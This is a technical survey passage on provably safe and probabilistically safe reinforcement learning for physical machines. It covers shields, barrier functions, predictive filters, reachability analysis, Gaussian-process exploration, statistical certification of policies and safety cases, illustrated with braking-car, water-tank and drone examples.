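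Replacement needs the least information, because one safe action is enough. If the filter already has a fallback controller, it can use that controller's action. The original shields could also accept a ranked list of actions from the learner and carry out the first safe one. They used an action outside the list only if every action on it was unsafe.

Projection requires a measure of distance between actions and an optimisation problem that always has a solution. It also tends to push the system to the edge of the safe set, where few safe actions remain for the next step and a small numerical error can leave none. Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless the designer already has a suitable barrier function or predictive controller.

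Masking requires knowing most or all of the safe actions at every step. With a short list of actions, the filter can check each one, set the probability of the unsafe ones to zero and rescale the rest. Continuous actions are harder to mask. Krasowski and colleagues propose stretching or shrinking the policy's full range of actions to fit the safe range, but this works only if both ranges are boxes with the same centre. The car's braking range has a different centre from its full range, which also includes acceleration.

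After training with replacement or projection, the filter has to stay in place, because the policy may never have learned to avoid unsafe actions. The choice of intervention also affects how well the policy learns and how smoothly the machine moves. A filter that switches to its fallback at the edge of the safe set, and back a moment later, can make the motion jerky if the policy keeps choosing actions that lead out of the set. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, consider such motion especially undesirable when a person shares control.

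### Shields from temporal logic

Shields suit rules about events and their order. The designer writes the rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as G ("always") and X ("at the next step") to ordinary logic. The example in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Each second, between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out either way. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The formula G(level < 100) expresses the rule against overflow.

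A program translates the rules into an automaton, a finite machine whose state records the relevant history, such as how long the valve has been open. It combines the automaton with an *abstraction*, a coarse finite model of everything the tank might do, and treats the combination as a game. In each round, the environment chooses any flow that the abstraction allows, and the controller chooses a valve setting. The program works backwards from the violations and removes every state from which the environment can force a violation. The controller can stay safe forever from any remaining state, so the shield permits an action only if it is certain to lead to one of these states.

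The game for the tank has 602 states. The resulting shield stops the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres. When the level gets too low, the shield opens the valve until there are at least 4 litres in the tank, since closing it for three seconds could drain 3 litres.

The learner has to save energy without being given information about how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The shield does not need this information either, because the game leaves out details that don't affect safety. The game can therefore be much smaller than the full system. Krasowski and colleagues still consider the method practical only for small sets of discrete states, so a continuous quantity such as a car's speed must first be divided into intervals.

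### Control barrier functions

The braking car has a natural measure of its margin of safety, the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance:

h = x − v²/10.

With 41 m of road left at 20 m/s, h is 1 m. A *control barrier function* generalises this idea. It is a function of the state that is zero or more inside a safe set and negative outside it, and from every state in the set some available action must keep it from falling too fast. In the discrete-time form that Zhao and colleagues give, leaving out uncertainty about the model, an action is permitted if

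h(sₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − η) h(sₜ),

where η, between 0 and 1, is the largest share of the margin that the system may lose in one step.

If the car brakes at a m/s² for 0.1 s, its new margin h in metres is −1 + 0.405a − 0.001a². With η = 0.5, h may halve to 0.5 m, so the car must brake at about 3.7 m/s² or more. With η = 1, h may fall to zero, and about 2.5 m/s² is enough. Both choices are safe. If the car always brakes as gently as permitted, then with η = 0.5 it brakes at about 3.7, 4.4 and 4.7 m/s² in the first three steps and then approaches 5 m/s². With η = 1, it brakes at about 2.5 m/s² for one step and has to brake at the full 5 m/s² from then on.

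A filter based on a barrier function usually works by projection, replacing the proposed action with the closest one that satisfies the condition. Many machines are *control-affine*, meaning that the rate of change of their state is a linear function of the action plus a term that does not depend on the action. For these machines, the condition, stated in continuous time as a limit on how fast h falls, is linear in the action. Finding the closest action is then a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly.

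The hard part is finding h. It is easy for the car, because full braking is clearly the best way to avoid a stationary obstacle straight ahead. The distance to the obstacle would not work as h on its own, because it doesn't account for the limits of the brakes. Hsu and colleagues report that existing methods for constructing barrier functions work for restricted classes of systems and struggle with complex robots, especially when several robots interact.

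### Filters that plan a way to safety

A *predictive filter* removes the need to find h by planning at every step. It searches for a sequence of actions that keeps all predicted states safe and ends in a *terminal set*, a small control-invariant set such as standstill. Among these sequences, it chooses one whose first action is as close as possible to the policy's proposal. The machine carries out only that first action, and the filter plans again at the next step. If the filter finds no new plan, the machine follows the rest of the old one, which still leads safely to the terminal set.

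With a planning horizon of a little over four seconds, the safe action closest to holding the car's speed is again braking at 2.5 m/s². That leaves just enough road for a full stop, so the filter outputs the same action here as a barrier function with η = 1.

*Model predictive shielding* is a simpler version that requires no optimisation. The filter simulates taking the proposed action for one step and then following a fixed fallback controller. If the simulation reaches the terminal set safely, the filter allows the action. Otherwise the fallback takes over immediately, so the car would brake at the full 5 m/s². One simulation per step takes little computation, but a poor fallback controller makes the filter intervene often. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares the states in which this method and two related ones leave the policy's action unchanged.

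Hsu and colleagues prove a version of the guarantee for a robot in a building it has never seen. The filter rejects any action that would leave the robot unable to stop within the space its sensors have already found to be free. The robot needs no map, but the proof assumes that nothing else in the building moves and that the sensors never mistake an obstacle for free space.

Full predictive planning is harder to run in real time. Krasowski and colleagues note that versions that allow for disturbances often require a linear model when the machine is fast. Moving obstacles are also a problem because the terminal set may then change over time, and Krasowski and colleagues know of no straightforward way to account for this while keeping the induction proof. Many early demonstrations used small or nearly linear systems that stayed well away from their physical limits, which is why *A predictive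 safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) tests its filter on racing.

### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis computes where a system can go when its model includes disturbances, such as wind or worn brakes, that may take any value within stated bounds. The *Hamilton–Jacobi* version works backwards from failure, in a game between a controller that tries to avoid it and a disturbance that tries to cause it. Let g(s) be the present margin, for instance the distance to the nearest obstacle, and f(s, a, d) the next state after action a and disturbance d. The computation starts from V = g at the end of the horizon and repeats

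V(s) ← min { g(s), max over a of min over d of V(f(s, a, d)) }

until V stops changing. V(s) is then the smallest margin that the system will ever have if both players play perfectly. The states with V ≥ 0 form the largest safe set that the model allows, and the filter accepts an action if V stays at zero or above for every possible disturbance.

This is the closest practical approach to the ideal filter, but it needs a value of V at every grid point. With 100 points per state variable, four variables require 10⁸ values, six require 10¹² and ten require 10²⁰. Hsu and colleagues put the limit at six continuous variables, and Krasowski and colleagues at four.

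*Set-based* reachability starts from the present state and follows a set of possible states forwards through time, enlarging the set wherever an exact calculation would be too difficult. If the car's brakes deliver anything between 4 and 5 m/s², a full stop from 20 m/s takes between 40 and 50 m, and the filter accepts an action only if the car would stop in time at every distance in that range. Krasowski considers this method especially suitable for surroundings with moving obstacles, because the filter can compute where other road users might go and keep the car's own set away from those places.

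The methods compare as follows, according to Krasowski and colleagues and Hsu and colleagues.

| Method | What the designer must supply | How computation grows |
|---|---|---|
| Shield | Rules in temporal logic and a finite abstraction that covers all relevant behaviour | Exponentially with the number of discrete states when building the shield; linearly with that number, and exponentially with the length of the rules, in use |
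| Control barrier function | A model, usually control-affine, and a valid function h | Up to exponentially with the number of state variables when finding h; one small quadratic program per step in use |
| Predictive filter | A model, a terminal set and a controller that stays inside it | One simulation or optimisation per step, heavy for large systems with complex constraints |
| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | A model and bounds on disturbances | Exponentially with the number of state variables |
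| Set-based reachability | A model, bounds on disturbances and sets of a suitable shape | Polynomially with the number of state variables, for most ways of representing the sets |

### The proof covers the model, not the world

All these methods need a model, and the main objection to hard guarantees is that the proof applies only to the model. Gurriet (2020), in *Applied Safety Critical Control*, sees a clear gap between results in control theory and real robots, and finds that practitioners mostly set safety margins by experience or rules of thumb. The survey by Krasowski and colleagues supports this view, since only six of the 47 papers that met its definition of provably safe reinforcement learning included experiments on physical machines.

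The proof guarantees the water tank's safety only if the tank behaves as the abstraction allows. Suppose a pipe bursts and 3 litres flow out each second, where the abstraction allows at most 1. If the shield lets the valve close at a level of 4 litres, the tank is dry in less than two seconds. The theorem remains true because the game counts any behaviour outside the abstraction as a win for the shield.

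Hsu and colleagues reply that critics mistake safety guarantees for promises of "absolute safety". A guarantee means that a particular kind of failure will not happen under stated conditions. These conditions are similar to an automated car's operational design domain, which lists the roads and weather in which it may drive. This answers the charge that guarantees are naive, but does not explain how anyone can know that the conditions hold.

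Bounds on disturbances are part of the answer. A model does not have to predict exactly what the system will do, as long as the real outcome always lies within the predicted set. This property is called *conformance*, and a designer can always achieve it by making the set larger. Hsu and colleagues mention the extreme case, a model in which any state can follow any other. That model is never wrong, but it is useless to a filter, which could not verify any action as safe if failure is possible. Short of that extreme, a larger set makes the filter more cautious. At 41 m from the obstacle, a car whose brakes always deliver 5 m/s² may travel at up to 20.2 m/s. If they might deliver only 4 m/s², the limit drops to 18.1 m/s, and at 2 m/s² it is 12.8 m/s.

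Designers choose the bounds by conformance testing. They record the real system and check whether the model's predicted sets contain every recorded movement. If one falls outside, they widen the bounds and test again. This can show that the model covers the recordings, but no number of recorded stops on dry roads will show how quickly a car brakes on ice. In practice, a hard guarantee therefore depends on a statistical estimate of how likely the system is to leave its bounds. The filter still limits this uncertainty to questions such as how well the brakes work, which engineers can test separately from the policy.

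The filter can also test its model while the system runs. Krasowski and colleagues describe work by Nathan Fulton and André Platzer in which a monitor checks whether the latest transitions fit the model. A later version uses several candidate models, and its guarantee holds as long as at least one of them is correct throughout. Such a monitor can react only after the system has done something the model ruled out, which may be too late.

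The filter needs an estimate of the state that is accurate to within a stated error, so Krasowski and colleagues conclude that the perception system must also be verified. This may be the hardest condition to meet for a machine that uses a neural network to recognise pedestrians.

Other people's behaviour is difficult to bound. If the filter assumes that everyone nearby might do the worst thing physically possible, it may find no safe action except standing still, which roboticists call the "freezing robot" problem. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype cars that took the exit instead of merging into moderately busy motorway traffic. Designers therefore weaken the specification, either by assuming that others follow certain rules or by excluding collisions that the machine could not have prevented. In traffic, this leads to the idea of legal safety.

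Too strict a specification can also prevent the system from doing its task. When Krasowski tested a filter for city driving, checks on lane changes and lane following helped the car reach its destination more often. Adding a check on crossing intersections made it arrive much less often, because the rule took no account of right of way. The proof was sound in both cases, but it is an assumption that a formal rule matches what people mean by safe driving, just as the braking rate is an assumption.

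### Larger systems and learned backup policies

Even with an accurate model, exact safe sets cannot be computed in practice for most robots. *A Scalable Safety Critical Control Framework for Nonlinear Systems* explains that computing control-invariant sets in advance does not scale, and that planning an optimal way to safety at every step takes too much computation. A neural network can approximate V without a grid, but Hsu and colleagues warn that a filter based on such a network comes with no guarantee.

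Yun and colleagues use a neural network where its errors do no harm. Their method, PS2-RL, starts from a small *base set* around a steady state, such as hovering for a drone, and a simple linear controller that provably keeps the system inside that set. They then train a backup policy to bring the system back to the base set from as far away as possible. The larger the region from which the backup policy succeeds within a fixed time, the more freedom the task policy has.

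The backup policy receives a reward of βᴺ if it reaches the base set safely after N steps and zero if it fails, where β is slightly below 1. With β = 0.99, the reward is about 0.61 for arriving after 50 steps and 0.37 after 100. The policy therefore learns to arrive safely and to prefer faster safe routes.

This network does not have to be verified, because at every step the filter simulates the backup policy from the current state and checks whether the simulated path stays safe and ends in the base set. A badly trained backup policy fails this check from more states, which shrinks the permitted region and makes the system more cautious but not unsafe.

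In the second phase, PS2-RL trains the task policy with the filter built in as its final layer. The layer calculates how a small change in the present action would alter each point of the simulated backup path, and applies a barrier condition at each point. For control-affine systems these conditions are linear in the action, so the layer can find the closest permitted action with a quadratic program. The backup policy's action always satisfies the conditions, so a solution exists. The number of conditions grows linearly with the length of the backup path, and the computation for these effects grows with the cube of the number of state variables. For ten variables this factor is 1,000, compared with the 10²⁰ grid points of a Hamilton–Jacobi computation.

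Yun and colleagues compared the learned region with the exact largest safe set for a three-variable model of a wheeled vehicle. With a long enough backup time, the region covered 98% of that set in the cross-section they examined.

The harder test uses a simulated four-rotor drone with ten state variables (three for position, three for velocity and four for orientation). The drone has to follow a vertical loop that rises to 3.5 m, but a ceiling at 3 m puts the top of the loop off limits. With a hand-designed backup policy, the drone could recover from 60% of the relevant states. Training the backup policy raised this share to 84% overall, and from 36% to 69% close to the ceiling. Each method in the table was trained from ten random starting points and then tested for 10,000 episodes. Soft actor-critic is a standard learning method without built-in safety constraints.

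| Method | Episodes without a violation | Typical position error |
|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 0.59 m |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Model predictive shielding | 100% | 1.99 m |
| Barrier-function filter | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Soft actor-critic, heavy penalty | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Soft actor-critic, Lagrange multiplier | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 70.0% | 10.62 m |

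The learned backup more than halved the error and kept every episode safe. But the heavy penalty was nearly as safe, with violations in about one episode in a thousand, none larger than 4 mm. Its position error was also smaller than every filter's except PS2-RL with the learned backup. A poor filter can reduce performance more than a well-chosen penalty does. The advantage of the filter is that, if the model is right, the designer knows before the first flight that the drone will stay below the ceiling.

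The trained system was fast enough, taking 0.62 milliseconds per decision on a single graphics processor and 0.82 milliseconds after Yun and colleagues added two side walls. When they removed the filter layer after training, every episode contained a violation, so the task policy had not learned to act safely without it.

The guarantee still requires a known model without random disturbances, exact knowledge of the state, a starting point from which the backup policy can recover, and control steps short enough that nothing goes wrong between them. In the wheeled-vehicle test, model predictive shielding had violations in 2.2% of episodes, which Yun and colleagues connect with its use at discrete sampling times. Their simulated machines followed the same equations as the filter's model, so a score of 100% confirms the mathematics and the code but does not test whether the model matches a real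 machine. They have not yet tried PS2-RL on hardware and leave uncertain dynamics and imperfect sensors to future work. Ten state variables are also far fewer than the 102 of the simulated humanoid that Achiam and colleagues trained with a limit on expected cost.

Fisac's group has worked on removing the assumption of a disturbance-free model. Hsu and colleagues describe a method in which a fallback policy trains against an adversary that learns to choose the worst disturbances. The filter then checks the fallback at every step against all disturbances within the bounds, which restores the guarantee but makes the system more cautious. Rao and colleagues use neither a prior model nor a separate filter, and train a single policy for both safety and reward. They prove that the policy is safe at all times once learning has fully converged. With neural networks, which only approximate that result,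 they report violations near zero.

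## Learning the safe limits from data

A hard guarantee requires a model that covers everything the real system can do, and designers rarely have such a model. Krause's group at ETH Zurich and others therefore let the system learn its safe limits as it runs, starting from a small region the designer knows is safe. The system moves beyond that region only where the data indicate that a violation is unlikely, and the designer accepts a small stated probability δ that the guarantee fails.

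### Widening a safe region

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) sets out the problem for systems with a few adjustable settings. The aim is to find the best setting by experiment, without knowing beforehand how the score depends on the setting and without ever trying one that scores below a safety threshold. Sui and colleagues tested their method, SafeOpt, on film recommendation and therapeutic spinal cord stimulation.

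SafeOpt models the score with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives a prediction μ and a standard deviation σ for every setting, including untested ones. Typically σ is small near the tested settings and grows with distance from them. Each setting gets an interval μ ± βσ, with β large enough that, with high probability, all the intervals contain the true scores. SafeOpt treats a setting as safe only if the bottom of its interval is above the threshold.

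Suppose engineers want a test car to brake as late as possible before a barrier and still stop at least 1 m short of it. They have not measured the brakes, but they know that braking from 60 m away is safe. The car tries this and stops with 20 m to spare. The Gaussian process might then predict the gaps in the second column.

| Braking point | Predicted gap after the trial at 60 m | Predicted gap after the trial at 50 m |
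|---|---|---|
| 55 m | 10 to 20 m | 14 to 16 m |
| 50 m | 2 to 18 m | 9 to 11 m |
| 45 m | −6 to 16 m | 2 to 8 m |
| 42 m | −11 to 15 m | −2 to 6 m |

After the first trial, 55 m and 50 m count as safe, but 45 m does not because the car might hit the barrier. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), which uses SafeOpt to tune a drone's controller, describes how the method picks the next trial. SafeOpt considers safe settings that might beat the best one so far and safe settings whose measurement might prove others safe. It then tries the one with the widest interval, which is 50 m here. The car stops 10 m short of the barrier, the intervals shrink, and 45 m becomes safe to try.

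SafeOpt converges to the best setting it can reach through safe trials, which may not be the best safe setting. It cannot reach a safe region that lies beyond an unsafe one. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* criticises most methods of this kind for needing a grid of settings and an extra parameter to express how regular the safety constraint is. *Efficient sample selection for safe learning* (2022) avoids the grid by solving a series of optimisation problems instead.

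A bigger limitation for reinforcement learning is that SafeOpt addresses only problems where a decision does not change the system's state. Such problems allow simpler algorithms and stronger guarantees, according to *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018). Berkenkamp, Turchetta, Schoellig and Krause addressed changing states in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017). Their learner uses a Gaussian process to model how the state changes, and widens the set of states from which its policy provably returns to a target.

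### Safety in every sampled model

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also from ETH Zurich, applies the same idea to whole policies. The next state is f(s, a) plus random noise, where f is unknown. Data from earlier runs leave a set of plausible versions of f, and a cautious learner would want a policy that meets its cost limit in the worst of them. Finding the worst one is intractable, so the method, SBSRL, draws a finite number M of complete models at random and requires the policy to meet a slightly stricter limit in every one:

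J_c(π, fₘ) ≤ d − Δ, for m = 1, …, M.

For the test car, this is like simulating thirty cars with different brakes and accepting only a policy that is safe for all thirty.

Before each run, SBSRL adjusts the sampled models to lie within the confidence intervals from all the data so far. It then looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that satisfy the constraint in every model. The policy must also visit states and actions where the model is uncertain enough for the run to be informative. This requirement has no effect if the safe policy with the highest predicted reward is already informative enough. Other methods typically give the learner a bonus for exploring, which designers have to tune. When no safe policy is informative enough, SBSRL stops learning and keeps the safe policy with the highest predicted reward.

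The safety proof needs only one of the sampled models to be close to the truth. If one of them differs from f by at most ζ in each state variable, a policy's expected cost in that model differs from its real expected cost by at most

Δ = ζ√n · T²C/σ,

where n is the number of state variables, T the number of steps, C the largest cost at one step and σ the standard deviation of the noise. A policy whose expected cost is at most d − Δ in the close model therefore has a real expected cost of at most d. The proof allows a chance δ that no sample is close and another δ that the confidence intervals are wrong, which gives the overall probability of 1 − 2δ.

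With 100 steps, four state variables, a maximum cost of 1 and noise of 0.1, the margin Δ equals 200,000ζ. Keeping the margin to at most one unit of cost therefore requires at least one sampled model to match reality to within 0.000005 everywhere.

The method can also need a huge number of samples. If a single sample has a chance p of being close enough, the method needs at least ln δ / ln(1 − p) samples, and p shrinks with every additional state variable. If the chance is 5% for each variable and δ is 0.05, two variables require about 1,200 samples and seven require almost four billion. The paper states that its bound can be large and reports that far fewer samples are enough in practice.

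Its experiments with Gaussian processes used 30 samples and two tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a moving cart, with five random starting points each. SBSRL met the cost limit in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. A version that applied the constraint only to the average model broke the limit in both tasks, which is good evidence for taking the model's uncertainty into account. But the main experiments drew fresh randomness at every step instead of sampling complete models, and the theorem does not cover that shortcut.

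For larger problems, SBSRL replaces the Gaussian process with five neural networks, but according to the paper, the guarantee does not carry over to this version. The team tested it on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a target behind a pile of tyres. The controller chose an action 60 times a second, using 45 numbers that described recent measurements and actions. Before learning began, the team collected 25,000 transitions with a safe but mediocre policy, or about seven minutes of driving if each control step gives one transition.

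The car then learned over 75 episodes, and the team repeated the experiment with three random seeds. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, with a limit of 15 to allow light contact with the tyres. SBSRL improved on the first policy's reward and stayed within the limit throughout, while the version that used only the average prediction had higher costs. Few of the methods described so far have been shown to learn from real data on a physical machine. But the experiment covers only one task, the limit permits some collisions, and no theorem covers the networks.

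### Why learning needs a safe start

The race car could learn safely because somebody had already driven it safely. SBSRL's theorem assumes Gaussian noise, a prior model whose error has a known bound, and at least one policy that stays below the cost limit by some margin in every model within that bound. The paper argues that nobody can certify a policy as safe without assumptions about how the system behaves.

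Algorithms that guarantee "zero violation" during learning rely on a similar assumption. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) presents one for problems with finitely many states and episodes of fixed length. "Zero violation" means that, with high probability, the *expected* cost is within budget in every episode. This is stricter than the usual measure, which lets episodes below budget offset those above it, but the actual cost of a particular episode can still exceed the budget.

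The learner must know a baseline policy whose expected cost is strictly below the budget, and must know what that cost is. It estimates the cost of each action from data and adds a margin for uncertainty. One part of the margin is

√(ln(HSAK/δ)/N),

where H is the number of steps in an episode, S, A and K are the numbers of states, actions and episodes, and N is the number of times the learner has taken that action in that state at that step. For 10 steps, 100 states, 4 actions, 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, this part is about 0.45 after 100 visits and 0.045 after 10,000, on a scale where costs run from 0 to 1. A second part allows for errors in the estimated transition probabilities. While the margins are this large, the learner may know of no policy within budget except the baseline.

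A baseline close to the budget also makes learning slower. Yu and colleagues prove a bound on the total reward lost during learning, and this bound is inversely proportional to the gap between the budget and the baseline's cost. With a budget of 10, the bound is five times as large for a baseline with a cost of 9 as for one with a cost of 5.

RECREG, Goodall and Belardinelli's method for spreading a risk budget over the steps of a run, assumes that its backup policy is already safe enough from every starting state. The guarantee holds from the first step of training if the transition probabilities are known, but if the learner has to estimate them, it holds only after the learner has tried every action in every state often enough. The number of visits needed for each state-action pair grows as (H/ε′)²·S, where H is the number of look-ahead steps, ε′ is the permitted error and S is the number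 of states. With 10 look-ahead steps, an error of 0.01 and 100 states, that is 100 million visits per pair, ignoring a constant and a logarithmic factor.

Those pairs include the dangerous actions that the shield is supposed to block. So the theorem describes what the learner can guarantee once it has the data, but not how to gather the data safely. In the experiments with estimated probabilities, the learner reached the required safety level in almost all of the small test environments, but the experiments measured safety over the last 100 episodes of training.

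A safe starting policy usually comes from an existing controller, a simulator or recorded data. Someone has to establish by other means that it is safe, and the safety of later learning depends on how well they do this.

### When the confidence intervals are wrong

The stated probability of failure accounts for chance variation in the data but not for mistaken assumptions. SBSRL's confidence intervals depend on a bound B on the prior model's error, which the designer supplies. If B is too small, the intervals are too narrow, and the true system may lie outside them despite the stated 95% or 99% confidence. No amount of data from the safe region can fully verify B, because B also limits how the system behaves where nobody has measured it. The designer faces the same difficulty in conformance testing, although SBSRL's intervals adapt as data come in.

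A change in conditions is harder to handle because all these methods assume that the system stays the same during learning. Suppose the test car has learned to brake 42 m before the barrier and reliably stops 2 m short. Rain then reduces its braking from 5 to 4 m/s², and the car hits the barrier at 8 m/s. The model's estimated uncertainty gave no warning because it had fallen with every dry stop.

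SBSRL as analysed could not widen its intervals, because it keeps each sampled model within the intersection of all earlier intervals, which can only shrink. This is valid for a fixed system but not for a car whose tyres wear out. A designer could discard the old data and return to the starting policy, provided that something detects the change in time and that policy is still safe. Braking from 60 m would still be safe, since the car now needs 50 m, but only because the engineers began with a large margin.

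### Shields that accept some risk

More data improves our knowledge of a system but doesn't make the system less random. A gust may blow a drone into an obstacle no matter how well the designer knows the weather. The deterministic shields described earlier reject every action that adds any risk, so in a random environment they may block most useful actions. Probabilistic shields instead aim to keep the chance of ever reaching a bad state below a threshold, such as 5%.

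A popular version, the δ-shield, checks each action separately and allows it if the resulting risk is not much higher than the lowest achievable risk in that state. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show that this guarantees nothing about the run as a whole, because two actions can each pass the test and together exceed the threshold.

They also prove that no shield can do everything a designer would like. For example, a drone might fly to site A or site B with equal probability. At each site, one action is safe and another causes a crash, and the probability of a crash over the whole flight must not exceed 50%. A policy that crashes only at A or only at B meets this threshold, but one that crashes at both does not.

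When the drone arrives at A and its policy proposes the action that causes a crash, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done at B. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with a policy that meets the threshold. If it allows the action, it must block the corresponding action at B, which interferes with the other acceptable policy. Heck and colleagues prove that for every threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can keep all policies within the threshold and also leave every acceptable policy alone, although a shield can do both when the threshold is zero.

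A designer therefore has to give up either guaranteed safety or some acceptable policies. An *optimistic* shield assumes that the policy acts as safely as possible on the paths not taken. It never blocks an acceptable policy but lets some unacceptable ones through. A *pessimistic* shield assumes the worst about those paths, which makes it safe, but in the experiments it was as restrictive as a deterministic shield. Heck and colleagues prefer *saturated* shields, which are safe and could not allow any more policies without becoming unsafe. In the example, such a shield might allow the crash at A and block the one at B.

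Their algorithm works towards a saturated shield by adding choices from past runs one at a time. It keeps each choice only if the worst policy the shield would then allow still meets the threshold. It can also do this while the system operates, but only between runs, because updating the shield halfway through a run could allow an unsafe policy even though each version of the shield is safe by itself.

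They tested the shields on a small corridor with a pit, two drone delivery tasks and a battery management problem. The table gives the results for one of the drone tasks, with a threshold of 20% and an agent that ignores safety.

| Shield | Chance of reaching a bad state | Share of actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 100% |
| Deterministic | 0% | 21% |
| δ-shield | 24% | 100% |
| Built during operation | 16% | 54% |
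| Built from recorded runs | 20% | 66% |

The new shields use the permitted risk, whereas the δ-shield had no effect. In the battery problem, the δ-shield also let through every action of an agent with a 48% risk, even with a threshold of 1%. But the new shields do not always help. For an agent that chose actions at random in the same drone task, the shield built from recorded runs allowed no more than the deterministic shield.

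All these guarantees require the exact probability of every transition. The largest test had about 87,000 states, so the computation is feasible, but the shields handle only randomness that the designer can already quantify. Heck and colleagues suggest combining the shields with methods that learn a model with formal guarantees on its accuracy.

When the probabilities are known, RECREG avoids some of the difficulty by checking each action against a fixed backup policy. Goodall and Belardinelli note that allowing the same amount of risk at every step is usually too cautious. Subtracting an action's whole future risk from the risk budget is no better, because the same danger is counted again at later steps. RECREG therefore subtracts only the risk of an immediate violation. In a grid game with a required safety probability of 99%, it earned an average reward of 26.3 and was safe in 99.7% of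 runs, while an earlier probabilistic shield earned 19.0 and was safe in 98.5%.

### Certifying a finished policy

If training takes place in a simulator, the designer can wait until the policy is complete to assess its safety. In *DEPLOY-RL*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) propose a statistical test for policies that control industrial processes. The test has three possible outcomes: deploy the policy, reject it, or defer and leave a conventional controller in charge. They tried it on a simulated paper mill and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant.

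The procedure first searches for conditions in which the policy fails, such as noisy sensors or delayed valves. Like SafeOpt, it uses a Gaussian process, but it concentrates on the boundary between success and failure and on conditions likely to occur in operation. The search took 152 simulated runs per policy, compared with 185 to 320 for the alternatives. A neural network then summarises the results in a risk score p̂ between 0 and 1.

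That score may be wrong, so Jang and colleagues calibrate it on 500 other policies whose failure rates they measure separately. They call a policy unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of test scenarios. The error is zero for a safe policy and 1 − p̂ for an unsafe one, and the margin q is the 451st smallest of the 500 errors. Their rule is to deploy a new policy if p̂ + q ≤ 0.05, reject it if p̂ > 0.05, and defer the decision otherwise. The chance that a new policy is both unsafe and deployed is then at most 10%.

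This bound is weaker than it may sound. If the rule deploys only half of all policies, up to 20% of the deployed ones could be unsafe without violating the bound. If no more than 49 of the 500 calibration policies are unsafe, at least 451 errors are zero, so the margin is also zero. The bound then holds mainly because most policies in the pool were already safe. If more than 49 are unsafe, the rule can deploy a policy only if the network gives all but at most 49 of the unsafe policies a score of 0.95 or higher.

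The bound also depends on the distributions of test scenarios and policies. Jang and colleagues draw the test scenarios from a mixture of 70% normal and 30% stressful conditions, which they call the deployment contract. The new policy must come from the same distribution as the calibration policies, which they produced from 18 training configurations with about 28 random seeds each. An engineer who trains a hundred policies and submits the one with the highest reward violates this requirement, because a policy selected for its reward may also take more risks.

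Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, sample a policy's runs to estimate the states from which the policy is probably safe. They assume that runs during training are representative of runs in use, and call this assumption trivial. It is trivial mathematically, but it fails when the weather, patients or raw materials change.

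In the simulations, 4.4% of the policies that DEPLOY-RL deployed were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best competing method. DEPLOY-RL reached a definite decision for 88.6% of policies. When conditions differed from the contract by 10%, the share of unsafe deployments rose to 7.2%. With a 30% difference, it rose to 19.4%, and repeated recalibration under the new conditions reduced it to 9.2%.

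## Requiring a safety case for the whole system

A policy can pass every test described so far and still hurt someone because a sensor was dirty or a load fell off when the machine braked. Safety engineers therefore want a *safety case*, an argument that covers the machine, its surroundings and the people who run it. A theorem about the learning algorithm is one piece of its evidence. Ibrahim Habli and Simon Burton of the University of York and Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University work in this tradition.

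In *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, the report of a 2024 seminar that Koopman helped to organise, Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues hold that "safety is a system property, not an ML component property". The same navigation policy may be harmless in a light, slow robot and deadly in a forklift truck. They would measure a learned component's *performance* and use the word "safety" only for the whole system. They also point out that a formal proof of safety depends on its context. Hsu and colleagues make much the same point in defending safety filters, but safety engineers also want someone to write down every condition and produce evidence for it.

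### Hazards, requirements and evidence

The basic vocabulary comes from older engineering standards. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which reproduces the international report ISO/IEC TR 5469, defines *harm* as injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity, and *safety* is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a safe machine can still carry some risk.

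*What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) uses a gas canister as an example. The hazard is the gas under high pressure, and the accident would be a violent rupture. Strong walls and a release valve both reduce the risk. A *safety requirement* turns such a measure into something engineers can check. If the canister normally holds gas at 10 bar, the requirements might be that the walls withstand 30 bar and the valve opens at 15 bar. Burst tests and valve tests supply the evidence. The *residual risk* is whatever risk remains, such as the chance that the canister corrodes and the valve jams.

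A safety case links these elements. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), York's guide for learned components, uses a common definition that ties the argument to "a given application in a given operating environment". The top claim might be that the canister is acceptably safe for storing this gas in a workshop. Engineers divide it into smaller claims until a test, an analysis or a proof can support each one. They also record the assumptions, for example that nobody will leave the canister beside a furnace.

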